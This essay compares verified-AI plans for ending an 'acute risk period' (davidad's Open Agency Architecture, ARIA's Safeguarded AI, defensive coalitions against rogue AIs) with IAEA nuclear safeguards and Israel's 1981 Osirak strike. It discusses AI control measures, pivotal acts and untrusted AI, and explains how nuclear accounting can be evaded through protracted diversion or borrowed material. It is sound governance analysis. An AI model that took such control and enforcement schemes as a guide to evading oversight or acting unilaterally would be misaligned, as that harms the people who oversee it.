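# Nuclear inspections and nuclear strikes as precedents for enforcing AI limits with verified AI

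## The plan to end the acute risk period with verified AI

Some AI safety researchers expect a period of years in which at least one company, state or small group could build an AI system that causes an irrecoverable catastrophe, and nothing reliably prevents this. They call it the acute risk period. One proposal for ending it is to build a very capable verified AI first, then use it to protect against, monitor or stop dangerous AI projects. A verified AI is one that its operators deploy only with a machine-checked proof that its behaviour meets a written specification, relative to a stated model of the world. Using verified AI to end the acute risk period is called stabilization.

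Stabilization would limit what other states and firms may build, including some that never agreed to be limited. Governments have tried to do the same with nuclear weapons, both through inspections that states accept by treaty and through attacks.

### The Open Agency Architecture

In 2022, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes as davidad, asked how best to build an AI that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without introducing dangers worse than those the world already faces. He reasoned from a near-worst case, assuming that when training could produce any of several behaviours, the system would acquire the most dangerous one. Good test results are weak evidence under that assumption, so he wanted proof. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, his first detailed answer, described a way to divide the work between many AI systems and many people so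 that no single AI both learns about the world and acts on it unchecked.

The work begins with a world model, a description of the world that a computer can calculate with and people can read. AI systems called modellers draft it from scientific data. Human experts review the changes, much as programmers review code, and a record shows who approved what and which disagreements the reviewers agreed to leave unresolved. Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which davidad proofread, that the model would start at quantum chemistry, without needing fundamental physics, and use whichever scale a situation calls for. For example, it would simulate molecules for a robot running a chemistry experiment but not for one in an ordinary room.

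Nobody knows the true probability of many events, so the model includes a set of probability distributions, and the later steps must succeed under the worst of them. This is the idea behind the "infra-Bayesian" mathematics that davidad uses.

Other AI systems, called elicitors, help stakeholders state what they want in the model's formal language. They also search for situations that satisfy every stated requirement but that people would hate, so that the stakeholders can fix the requirements. Most of the requirements are prohibitions. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's analogy that a person who understands nothing about music can still protect their ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Similarly, davidad hoped to define harm as the crossing of boundaries, such as the boundary between a person's body and everything outside it. Such a specification could cover deaths from violence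 or pandemics, but probably not deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

The next step is to search for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation the system may meet. A learning algorithm trains inside the world model, as DeepMind's MuZero trained on board games, while a separate program looks for ways the current policy could fail. A model checker then tries to prove that *P*(harm | π) ≤ ε for every *P* in *M*, where π is the policy, *M* is the set of distributions in the world model, and ε is the highest risk that the stakeholders will accept. Capable but untrusted AI can suggest where to look for the proof. Its suggestions affect how long the checking takes but cannot make a false proof pass.

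Several policies may meet this standard. A bargaining solver calculates how well each stakeholder would do under each policy and picks one for which no alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. The stakeholders then receive reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to deploy it, for instance by weighted majority vote.

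Deployment has a time limit. A top-level policy hands tasks to narrow systems, which are penalized in training for running past the deadline so that they shut down by themselves. How long the top level should run is less settled. davidad wrote that the founding coalition might choose "some number of decades". Kolly and Segerie give a week for the top level and a minute for the narrow systems, and warn that a partial list of safety requirements that is good enough for some weeks could be risky over decades.

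It is unclear whether the plan can work. The proof covers only the world model, so it does not rule out harm by a route that the model omits. Verification tools had improved fast, from handling networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 to about a million in 2022 by Kolly and Segerie's account, but checkers for agents that learn by trial and error still handled only simple environments. Davidad thought that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post found that very implausible, and doubted that the method could prove even one robot factory safe. About two years later, one of the post's two writers reviewed the plan and named the complete lack of prototypes as his main worry.

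### What the plan says about everyone else

Davidad recognized that proving one AI safe does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. In the discussion below his draft, he said he would prefer AI systems that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but he feared that plans for those would come too late without a parallel plan for an "anti-AGI defensive TAI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and TAI (transformative AI) is powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

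He did not say what the defensive system would do to a project it found, but there are hints of its reach. A footnote in the draft mentions a first phase in which the system is "building planetary-scale infrastructure". Kolly and Segerie give "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot" as examples of what the stakeholders might choose, and either would affect a great many people who had no part in the choice.

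They call such a course a pivotal process, meaning a change large enough to end the acute risk period that many actors bring about over time, through institutions they take part in. A pivotal act is a change of the same size brought about by a single action of one actor or small group. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued against planning such acts at all. Even the plan's sympathizers use the terms inconsistently. A later reviewer called it the only plan that could produce an AI capable of "a true pivotal act", and liked it because it might do so in a somewhat democratic way. Both labels seem fair, because the coalition's members would have negotiated for years and voted, while a government that never joined would see one group switch on one system.

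The plan starts with forming a coalition. Davidad wanted a strategy that an "implementation-adequate coalition" would prefer to the default, meaning roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers who matter for AI, each judging by its own preferences. Such a coalition can be large enough to act even if important states and firms stay out. In the roadmap that Kolly and Segerie reproduce, the leading laboratories agree to invest together by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium builds the system by 2029. Davidad compared the structure to the International Space Station, with companies and countries each supplying parts. The laboratories would also have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and Kolly and Segerie warned that the plan could fail quickly if the major ones did not all agree.

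A holdout is a state or firm that has not accepted a limit meant to control its conduct. Before deployment, a holdout can wreck the plan by racing ahead. After deployment, it faces a system far more capable than anything it owns. The 2022 draft gives it some protection, since davidad wanted the specification to include a minimum for everyone, such as resources for at least their previous standard of living. He left open whether a holdout could refuse monitoring, who would decide that its data centre was dangerous, and what would happen to the data centre then. The bargaining solver does not resolve these questions, because it weighs the interests of stakeholders, and Kolly and Segerie note that nobody had settled who the stakeholders are or how much each should count.

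### Safeguarded AI

In March 2024 davidad marked the draft as largely outdated. He replaced it with the thesis of a programme he directed at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) kept the world model, the specification and the proof, and used them in a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI agent operate only within agreed and checked limits. The first demonstrations were to be modest, in fields such as balancing electricity grids or planning clinical trials. Ultimately, he hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could restrict frontier AI to such systems, still earn more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime, and have a defence against "rogue AIs" within 15 years.

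An appendix models why rivals might agree to this. Two players each choose between the safe path and mainstream AI. The safe path yields a fraction α₀ of the mainstream value for the first *T* years, and all of it once the acute risk period is over. If γ is the yearly discount factor, the safe path is worth α = α₀(1 − γ^*T*) + γ^*T* of the mainstream one. If *T* is ten years, α₀ is 16.9% and the interest rate is 5.33%, α is about 66%. The players give up about a third of the value in return for a lower chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing.

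When the wait is short, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by committing if the other commits and by racing if the other races. On Dalrymple's chart, this holds for waits of up to about 14 years. Longer waits turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Beyond about 25 years, the players no longer want joint restraint at all. Dalrymple put the currently perceived wait at 30 years, so the programme's task was to change that perception. In the model, a holdout who races while the other player commits nearly always wins. Neither player can inspect or stop the other, so restraint depends entirely on making commitment attractive enough.

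ARIA has since moved away from that hope. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that a dedicated team to train specialised ones was no longer worth funding. Nora Ammann has taken over as programme director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software, and it ends in late 2027. Its page on ARIA's site, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gives a budget of £59m and lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22m. A gatekeeper does little about a dangerous model that anyone can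 run without one, and ARIA concedes on the same page that events falsified an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Dalrymple seems to have gone further. According to the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, he thinks that coordinating the world to make everyone use AI safely is out of reach because of China's drive to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. He now expects rogue AIs to appear and well-behaved AIs to form a defensive coalition, using formal proofs to establish trust with one another. He still thinks that the United States and China could agree to restrict misuse. So the 2022 plan no longer has a funded programme working towards it, though it remains an unusually explicit account of how verified AI might end the acute risk period. Under the newer idea, a defensive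 coalition would still have to decide what to do about a holdout whose project it regards as a threat.

### Two nuclear precedents

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. They let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use accounting, surveillance and inspections, together known as safeguards, to check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Governments know the rules before they join, and the treaty allows them to withdraw.

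On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would help Iraq build a bomb. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted safeguards. Israel acted without Iraq's consent and without authority from the United Nations Security Council, which makes the strike a case of unilateral counterproliferation.

A verified AI could help inspectors check data centres whose owners had agreed to inspection, or it could disable the data centres of owners who had not. It could be proved to follow its specification in either case, because a specification can permit an attack. The two precedents are meant to help answer which of these uses stabilization would resemble once some states and firms decline to join, and how those states and firms would see it.

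## What states agree to under IAEA safeguards

### The bargain in the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines nuclear-weapon states as those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Among its members, only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet that definition, and all others count as non-nuclear-weapon states. The bargain between the two groups takes up only a few of the treaty's eleven articles. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) provides the full text on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

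Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, on their territory or under their control elsewhere. Every member also agrees in Article III not to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material. A government that wants to buy reactor fuel abroad therefore has a reason to let inspectors in.

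In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that can help others develop it promise to cooperate. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the nuclear arms race. It sets no deadline, and no inspector checks whether the nuclear-weapon states are keeping this promise. Many other governments regard this as discrimination.

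Article X allows a member to withdraw if the member itself decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

The treaty does not limit how much plutonium a state may hold or how far it may enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, above the 0.7% found in nature. The treaty therefore allows a non-nuclear-weapon state to build plants that shorten its breakout time, if it declares them and uses them peacefully. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break a limit and having the forbidden capability. Some states have accepted stricter limits in separate agreements, and the Security Council has imposed some on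 Iran.

### Three acts of consent

The IAEA gets its fullest powers in a country only after the government has joined the NPT, concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement and accepted the Additional Protocol.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. They accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials, under item-specific agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

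The NPT requires each non-nuclear-weapon state that joins to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements are modeled on INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, approved in April 1971. Earlier safeguards were much narrower. The first rules, from 1961, covered only reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Later rules added larger reactors and fuel plants, but still applied only to the items that a particular agreement covered. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, and gives the IAEA both the right and the duty to check it.

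A few states have joined the treaty without completing this step. At the end of 2024, Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* listed Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan as having no comprehensive agreement in force, though South Sudan was not an NPT member. Other states have an agreement, but a state with hardly any nuclear material can attach a small quantities protocol that suspends most of the inspection provisions. The Board tightened the protocol's standard text in 2005, and some states still have not adopted the change. The IAEA (2025) told its General Conference that it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion about these states.

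The five nuclear-weapon states are not required to accept safeguards, but each has made a voluntary offer agreement. They choose which facilities to offer, and the agreements let them withdraw material from safeguards.

The Additional Protocol widens what a state declares and where inspectors may go. The Board approved the model text in May 1997. The IAEA could not impose the new powers, because they went beyond the authority that states had given it, so a state may decline the protocol. Amending the NPT would have been little easier, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the Board, and then binds only the states that ratify it.

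### Declaring and counting nuclear material

Safeguards begin with the state filling in an IAEA questionnaire for each facility, describing its layout, the form and flow of its nuclear material, and how the operator accounts for that material. For a new plant, the first information is due as soon as the state decides to build it. Inspectors check the building against this information and use it to choose where to take measurements and put cameras.

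The full procedures apply to uranium only once it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they do not cover uranium in a mine. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows, such as fueling a submarine reactor. It must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and promise not to use the material in explosives, but inspectors do not apply the usual checks while the material is being used this way.

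The IAEA divides each facility into material balance areas, zones in which people can measure what enters and what leaves. The operator records every movement and, at intervals, takes stock of everything present. The resulting list, as Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes it, gives the type, quantity, location and physical form of the material. The state sends it to the IAEA, which compares it with the records. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

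MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

In a store of complete fuel assemblies, people can count the items, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, MUF is almost never zero because every measurement is slightly wrong. It can even be negative, as if the plant had gained material.

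How large a discrepancy matters depends on how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA works with the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA also estimates a conversion time, meaning how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's glossary gives these values:

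| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

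The conversion times are based on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has the factories, has tested the processes with substitute materials, and has built every non-nuclear part of the bomb. Moving the material and assembling the weapon would take extra time.

Conversion times determine how quickly the IAEA needs to detect a diversion. A yearly visit may be enough for low enriched uranium but could come eleven months too late for plutonium metal. The IAEA decides how often to check each step on the path to bomb material based on its detection time, an estimate of how long inspectors have between that step and the end of the path.

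The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks on its nuclear sites (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, Reuters). If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain 440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. The same 264.5 kg in low enriched uranium would amount to only about 3.5 significant quantities, because a state would have more enriching left to do. Neither number is a count of bombs, since a designer might need more or less material than the IAEA assumes.

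### What the accounts can miss

Measurement error limits what accounting can find. Suppose that the errors in MUF follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and standard deviation σ. When nothing is missing, MUF will still exceed 1.645σ in 5% of cases. If the IAEA accepts that rate of false alarms, it sets the alarm at 1.645σ.

Now suppose that somebody removes an amount *L*. The results then cluster around *L* instead of zero. For 95% of them to exceed the alarm level, *L* must lie a further 1.645σ above it:

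*L* = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A loss therefore has to be about 3.3 standard deviations of measurement error before the accounts reveal it with 95% probability.

This is a severe problem at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1% of the plutonium when such a plant closes its accounts, compared with 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant. These figures come from operating experience in the 1970s, and good laboratories may do better today. A hypothetical plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and takes stock once a year would have a σ of 80 kg, so the accounts would reliably reveal only losses above about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If somebody took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

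Taking stock more often makes smaller losses detectable, because less material passes through in each period. If the 1% error also holds for a month, monthly accounts would lower the detectable loss to about 22 kg. To detect a sudden loss of 8 kg, the plant would have to close its accounts roughly every 11 days. With 33 tests a year and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the IAEA would expect one or two false alarms a year at a plant that had diverted nothing. Closing the accounts this often would also be expensive, because the operator has to measure what is inside the tanks and pipes each time.

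A careful diverter can get around even this by taking a quarter of a kilogram in each period. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion and looks for it by adding up MUF over many periods, but the errors add up as well. If the errors in the 33 periods are independent, which is the most favourable case, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 14 kg and the detectable loss is about 46 kg, nearly six significant quantities. If the same faulty instrument biases every measurement, the total is no better than the yearly account. Bringing the detectable loss in a yearly account down to 8 kg would require an error of 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of what the IAEA expects.

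### Seals, cameras and inspections

Physical checks cover part of this gap. After inspectors measure a container of plutonium, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it since. Cameras record whether anyone moves it. The seals and cameras maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing where the material is and that nobody has touched it, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again at each visit. In 2023 the IAEA checked 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras.

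The record is much less useful once it is interrupted. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said in June 2026 that if inspectors returned to Iran, they would first check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of it was missing, as Kelly reported. The 440.9 kg figure was an estimate of how much uranium Iran had before the attacks, and it doesn't show where that uranium is now.

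Inspectors visit soon after an operator takes stock, to check its list against the material present, and may return between stocktakings in case somebody has removed a large amount at once. They count and weigh items, measure their radiation, and send samples to IAEA laboratories near Vienna. They do not examine every item in full. In one example from the glossary, inspectors count all the fresh fuel but plan the closer checks to have only a 50% chance of catching a gross defect. Raising that chance requires more inspectors and more time at the plant.

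The IAEA lists several ways a state could deceive inspectors: dummy fuel assemblies, false records, material borrowed from another facility for the length of an inspection, and obstacles to access. Used fuel in a storage pool gives off a faint blue glow, so inspectors can tell it from dummies with a special viewer. Borrowed material is harder to detect by checking one facility, which is one reason to compare the accounts of all a state's facilities.

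In 2023 the IAEA carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, which took 14,302 days. It also collected 565 samples of nuclear material and 600 environmental samples, and acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images. Inspections are meant partly to deter states by making early detection likely, though according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the deterrent effect can't really be measured.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

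All these checks start from a list written by the state itself. An inspector can confirm that a declared reactor contains the right fuel and still know nothing about a workshop 50 kilometres away. Iraq exploited this by admitting inspectors to its declared sites under a comprehensive agreement while it worked on nuclear weapons elsewhere. Outsiders learned how far that work had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

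Before 1991, safeguards concentrated on declared material, and Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat this period as a distinct stage in the system's history. Comprehensive agreements already covered all nuclear material, including any that a state had hidden, so secret sites were within the IAEA's remit, but it lacked good ways to find them. In 1993 it began a review called Programme 93+2, which separated the improvements it could make under existing agreements from those that needed new consent from states. The second group became the Additional Protocol.

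A state that accepts the protocol reports to the IAEA on many things outside ordinary nuclear accounts, including uranium mines, plants that concentrate ore, material exempted from safeguards, and some waste that contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can also visit more places, under what the IAEA calls complementary access. They can then compare the parts of a nuclear programme with one another. If mines produce more uranium than the declared plants can use, for example, the state has to explain where the rest went.

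Each year the IAEA weighs a state's declarations, its inspectors' findings and information from other sources, including satellite images, published research and tips from other governments. For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, it may reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. It first reached this conclusion in 1999, for one state. States have reason to want it, both for their reputation and because the IAEA can then reduce routine checks at some of their facilities. Without the protocol, a state can get only a conclusion about the material it declared.

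El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report, gives figures from the IAEA's statement for 2025. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Of these states, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 138 of those also had Additional Protocols. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 138. For the other 63, it could vouch only for declared material because its evaluation of possible undeclared activities was not finished. It also vouched only for declared material in 32 states without protocols. It drew no conclusion for 11 states that kept the old small quantities protocol, or for three NPT members that still had no comprehensive agreement.

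Nearly every state has accepted inspection of what it declares, but the IAEA vouched for the absence of hidden material in fewer than half of those with comprehensive agreements. Many of the others have few nuclear activities, and the evaluation takes years, so the lack of a conclusion does not suggest that they are hiding anything. The broader conclusion itself means only that the IAEA examined the available information and found no indication of a secret programme, and a sufficiently small and well-hidden programme could leave none.

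Safeguards cannot establish what a government intends either. The IAEA plans its work using acquisition path analysis, in which staff list the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material. For example, a state might divert used fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at an undeclared one. The definition in the IAEA's glossary explicitly excludes any judgement about whether the state wants to follow such a route. Inspectors could not easily judge this anyway, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs.

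### From the Board of Governors to the Security Council

When inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, or a state refuses access, the IAEA's staff report their technical assessment to the Director General, who takes it to the Board of Governors. The Board may ask for more evidence before deciding. Before it voted on Iran in June 2025, it asked the Director General for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared material, which he delivered as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

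The Board then decides whether the state is in non-compliance. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that governments have never agreed what "non-compliance" means. The term appears in neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements. The glossary defines it as a violation of obligations under a safeguards agreement, but this definition has no legal force. She thinks the Board probably prefers the vagueness because it leaves room to handle unusual cases. The vagueness also lets politics influence the decision, since the Board's members are governments with allies and rivals.

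The IAEA can find a state non-compliant without proving that it is building a weapon, because the stated purpose of safeguards is to detect the diversion of material to bombs or "for purposes unknown". A state can be in breach by hiding material or refusing to explain traces of uranium that inspectors found. Either may point to a weapons programme, but Alvira insists that a finding of non-compliance does not prove that one exists.

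The Board can refer the matter to the United Nations. In February 2003 it declared North Korea to be in further non-compliance and reported this to the General Assembly and the Security Council, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). In the same resolution, the Board reported that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had not diverted material. The case reached the Council because North Korea had kept inspectors from doing their work, and they did not need to find a bomb first.

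The IAEA cannot fine a government, seize uranium or close a plant. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, observes that enforcement depends on the preferences of individual countries, especially the most powerful ones. The Security Council responded to an earlier referral of Iran with economic sanctions, which helped bring about negotiations. But any of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five states the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, can veto a resolution. Under a similar treaty on chemical weapons, Wasil notes, inspectors' findings put Syria in violation, but Russia backed Syria and the Council could not agree on stricter measures.

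A state can also stop cooperating while its obligations continue. In mid-2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Grossi told the Board that a national law could not create obligations for the IAEA and that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force (IAEA, 2025). He was surely right about the law, but his statement did not reopen the sites. In a joint statement in June 2026, Britain, France, Germany and the United States complained that inspectors had spent a year without access to Iran's most sensitive facilities. They added that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

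Other governments are then free to negotiate, impose sanctions of their own or accept the uncertainty. A state that joins the NPT does not consent to being attacked if it breaks the rules. The treaty's preamble restates the duty of all states under the United Nations Charter not to threaten or use force against one another. Israel nonetheless struck Iranian nuclear sites a day after the Board's finding of June 2025. Alvira notes reports that Israel timed the attack to follow the finding and used the finding to justify war, although the Board had not found that Iran was building a bomb.

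## The strike on Osirak and what it achieved

Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 followed a practice it began in Iraq in 1981. Such attacks are a form of unilateral counterproliferation, in which one state or a few act to damage a weapons programme without the target's consent or the Security Council's authority. The term covers sabotage and the killing of scientists as well as air strikes, but not a war the Council has authorized, even against the same targets.

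### A French reactor outside Baghdad

Political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* dates Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons to 1971, when its government feared that Israel was building an arsenal. Around the end of 1974, Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor, which was cooled by ordinary water and much worse at making plutonium, along with a smaller reactor. The pair became known as Osirak.

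That September, Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iraq also had little civilian use for the reactor. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who helped to buy it, told CNN (2003) that Iraq had three nuclear physicists at the time and was not making full use of the Soviet reactor it already owned. He said the French laughed when they heard this and sold the reactor anyway.

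The new reactor was under safeguards, but Iraq and the IAEA had not yet settled the detailed inspection arrangements because the reactor was not yet running. French technicians worked on the site and would have stayed until 1989 under the contract. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93%. It contained about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half of the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

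Israel first tried to persuade France and the United States to stop the project, and it also used sabotage. Jeffrey Fields writes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israeli agents bombed the reactor core in spring 1979 while it was awaiting shipment in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer, but only damaged it. Reiter adds that Israeli agents may have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. In September 1980, in the first days of the Iran–Iraq War, Iranian jets hit the research centre and damaged some secondary buildings.

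On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes. All eight planes returned. The attack killed at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

### Israel's claim of self-defence

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, defended the raid by invoking the Holocaust. "We shall not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction", he said, in words that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) treats as the start of the "Begin doctrine". Israel's legal case was narrower. It went roughly as follows:

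1. Iraq was about to start a reactor that it would use to make nuclear weapons.
2. The main target of those weapons would be Israel.
3. Neither diplomacy nor inspections would stop Iraq.
4. Israel had to act before the reactor started, because bombing it afterwards would spread radioactive material over Baghdad.
5. The attack was therefore self-defence, which Article 51 of the United Nations Charter permits.

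Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally and allow no force before an attack. Others think an older customary right survives alongside the Charter, and they usually take its limits from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

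This standard allows pre-emptive force against an attack believed to be imminent, but not preventive force against a danger that may arise later. The facts of the Osirak raid fit the term "preventive" much better, although Israel and some of its defenders called the raid pre-emptive.

Israel had good reason to suspect Iraq's intentions, given Saddam's speech and the odd choice of reactor, but it overstated what Iraq had done with the reactor. Country Studies, a reference series, records an Israeli statement that Iraq was already producing nuclear bombs at the plant, which was impossible because the reactor had never run. Iraq was hostile to Israel and had not signed an armistice after the 1948 war. But Hamza told CNN that the scientists had wanted two or three bombs to deter Israel and to bargain with at a peace conference, and that they did not fear Saddam would use one until around the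 time of the 1991 Gulf War. A hostile government's future capability is a serious worry, but nobody would ordinarily call it an attack.

The argument about radiation is the most sympathetic part of Israel's case, since bombing the reactor after it started running could have killed many people in Baghdad. But it shows only that Israel's chance to attack with the least harm was about to end, not when Iraq would have had a bomb, let alone used one. On any estimate, Iraq still had to run the reactor, extract plutonium and design a weapon, which left years to try other means.

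A defender of the raid can answer that Webster's test, which arose from an attack on a steamboat, is poorly suited to nuclear weapons. Colonel Patrick Sullivan, who directs the Modern War Institute at West Point, explains that if a state waits until its enemy has tested a bomb, a failed strike could bring a nuclear reply. If it waits until the enemy is weeks from having enough material, it needs near-perfect intelligence. A cautious government will therefore want to strike earlier, and the more cautious it is, the more easily it can justify bombing a peaceful energy programme. Sullivan suspects that there's no clear point at which an attack on a nuclear programme stops being preventive.

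This is a real problem for the *Caroline* standard, but relaxing the standard would let each state judge for itself which reactors are dangerous. Iraq could have used Israel's argument to justify bombing Dimona, a reactor that Israel had never placed under safeguards and whose products threatened Iraq. Israel would hardly have accepted that as self-defence.

### What the Security Council and the IAEA did

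On 19 June 1981 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel not to repeat or threaten such acts. It described the raid as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, and said Iraq was entitled to appropriate redress. It also urged Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and Israel kept Dimona closed to inspectors.

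Council members condemned the raid for different reasons. Britain's representative said that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that there had been no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence, an argument that closely follows Webster's test. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, objected that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her objection leaves open whether a state that had exhausted them could lawfully do what Israel did.

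The IAEA's Board of Governors condemned Israel on 12 June 1981, and its director general, Sigvard Eklund, warned that the attack had damaged the credibility of safeguards. Inspectors had found Iraq in compliance, so to the agency it looked as if a state outside the NPT had bombed a member for doing what the treaty allowed. Later that year, the IAEA's General Conference described the raid as an "attack against the Agency and its safeguards regime" and suspended assistance to Israel.

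Further punishment depended largely on the United States. Among President Reagan's advisers, Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, wanted to press Israel to join the NPT and compensate Iraq, while others wanted to protect relations with an ally. The United States delayed the delivery of four F-16s and warned other governments that it might reconsider its participation in the IAEA if they expelled Israel. In 1982 a motion to suspend Israel failed, and members settled for rejecting the Israeli delegation's credentials at that year's conference.

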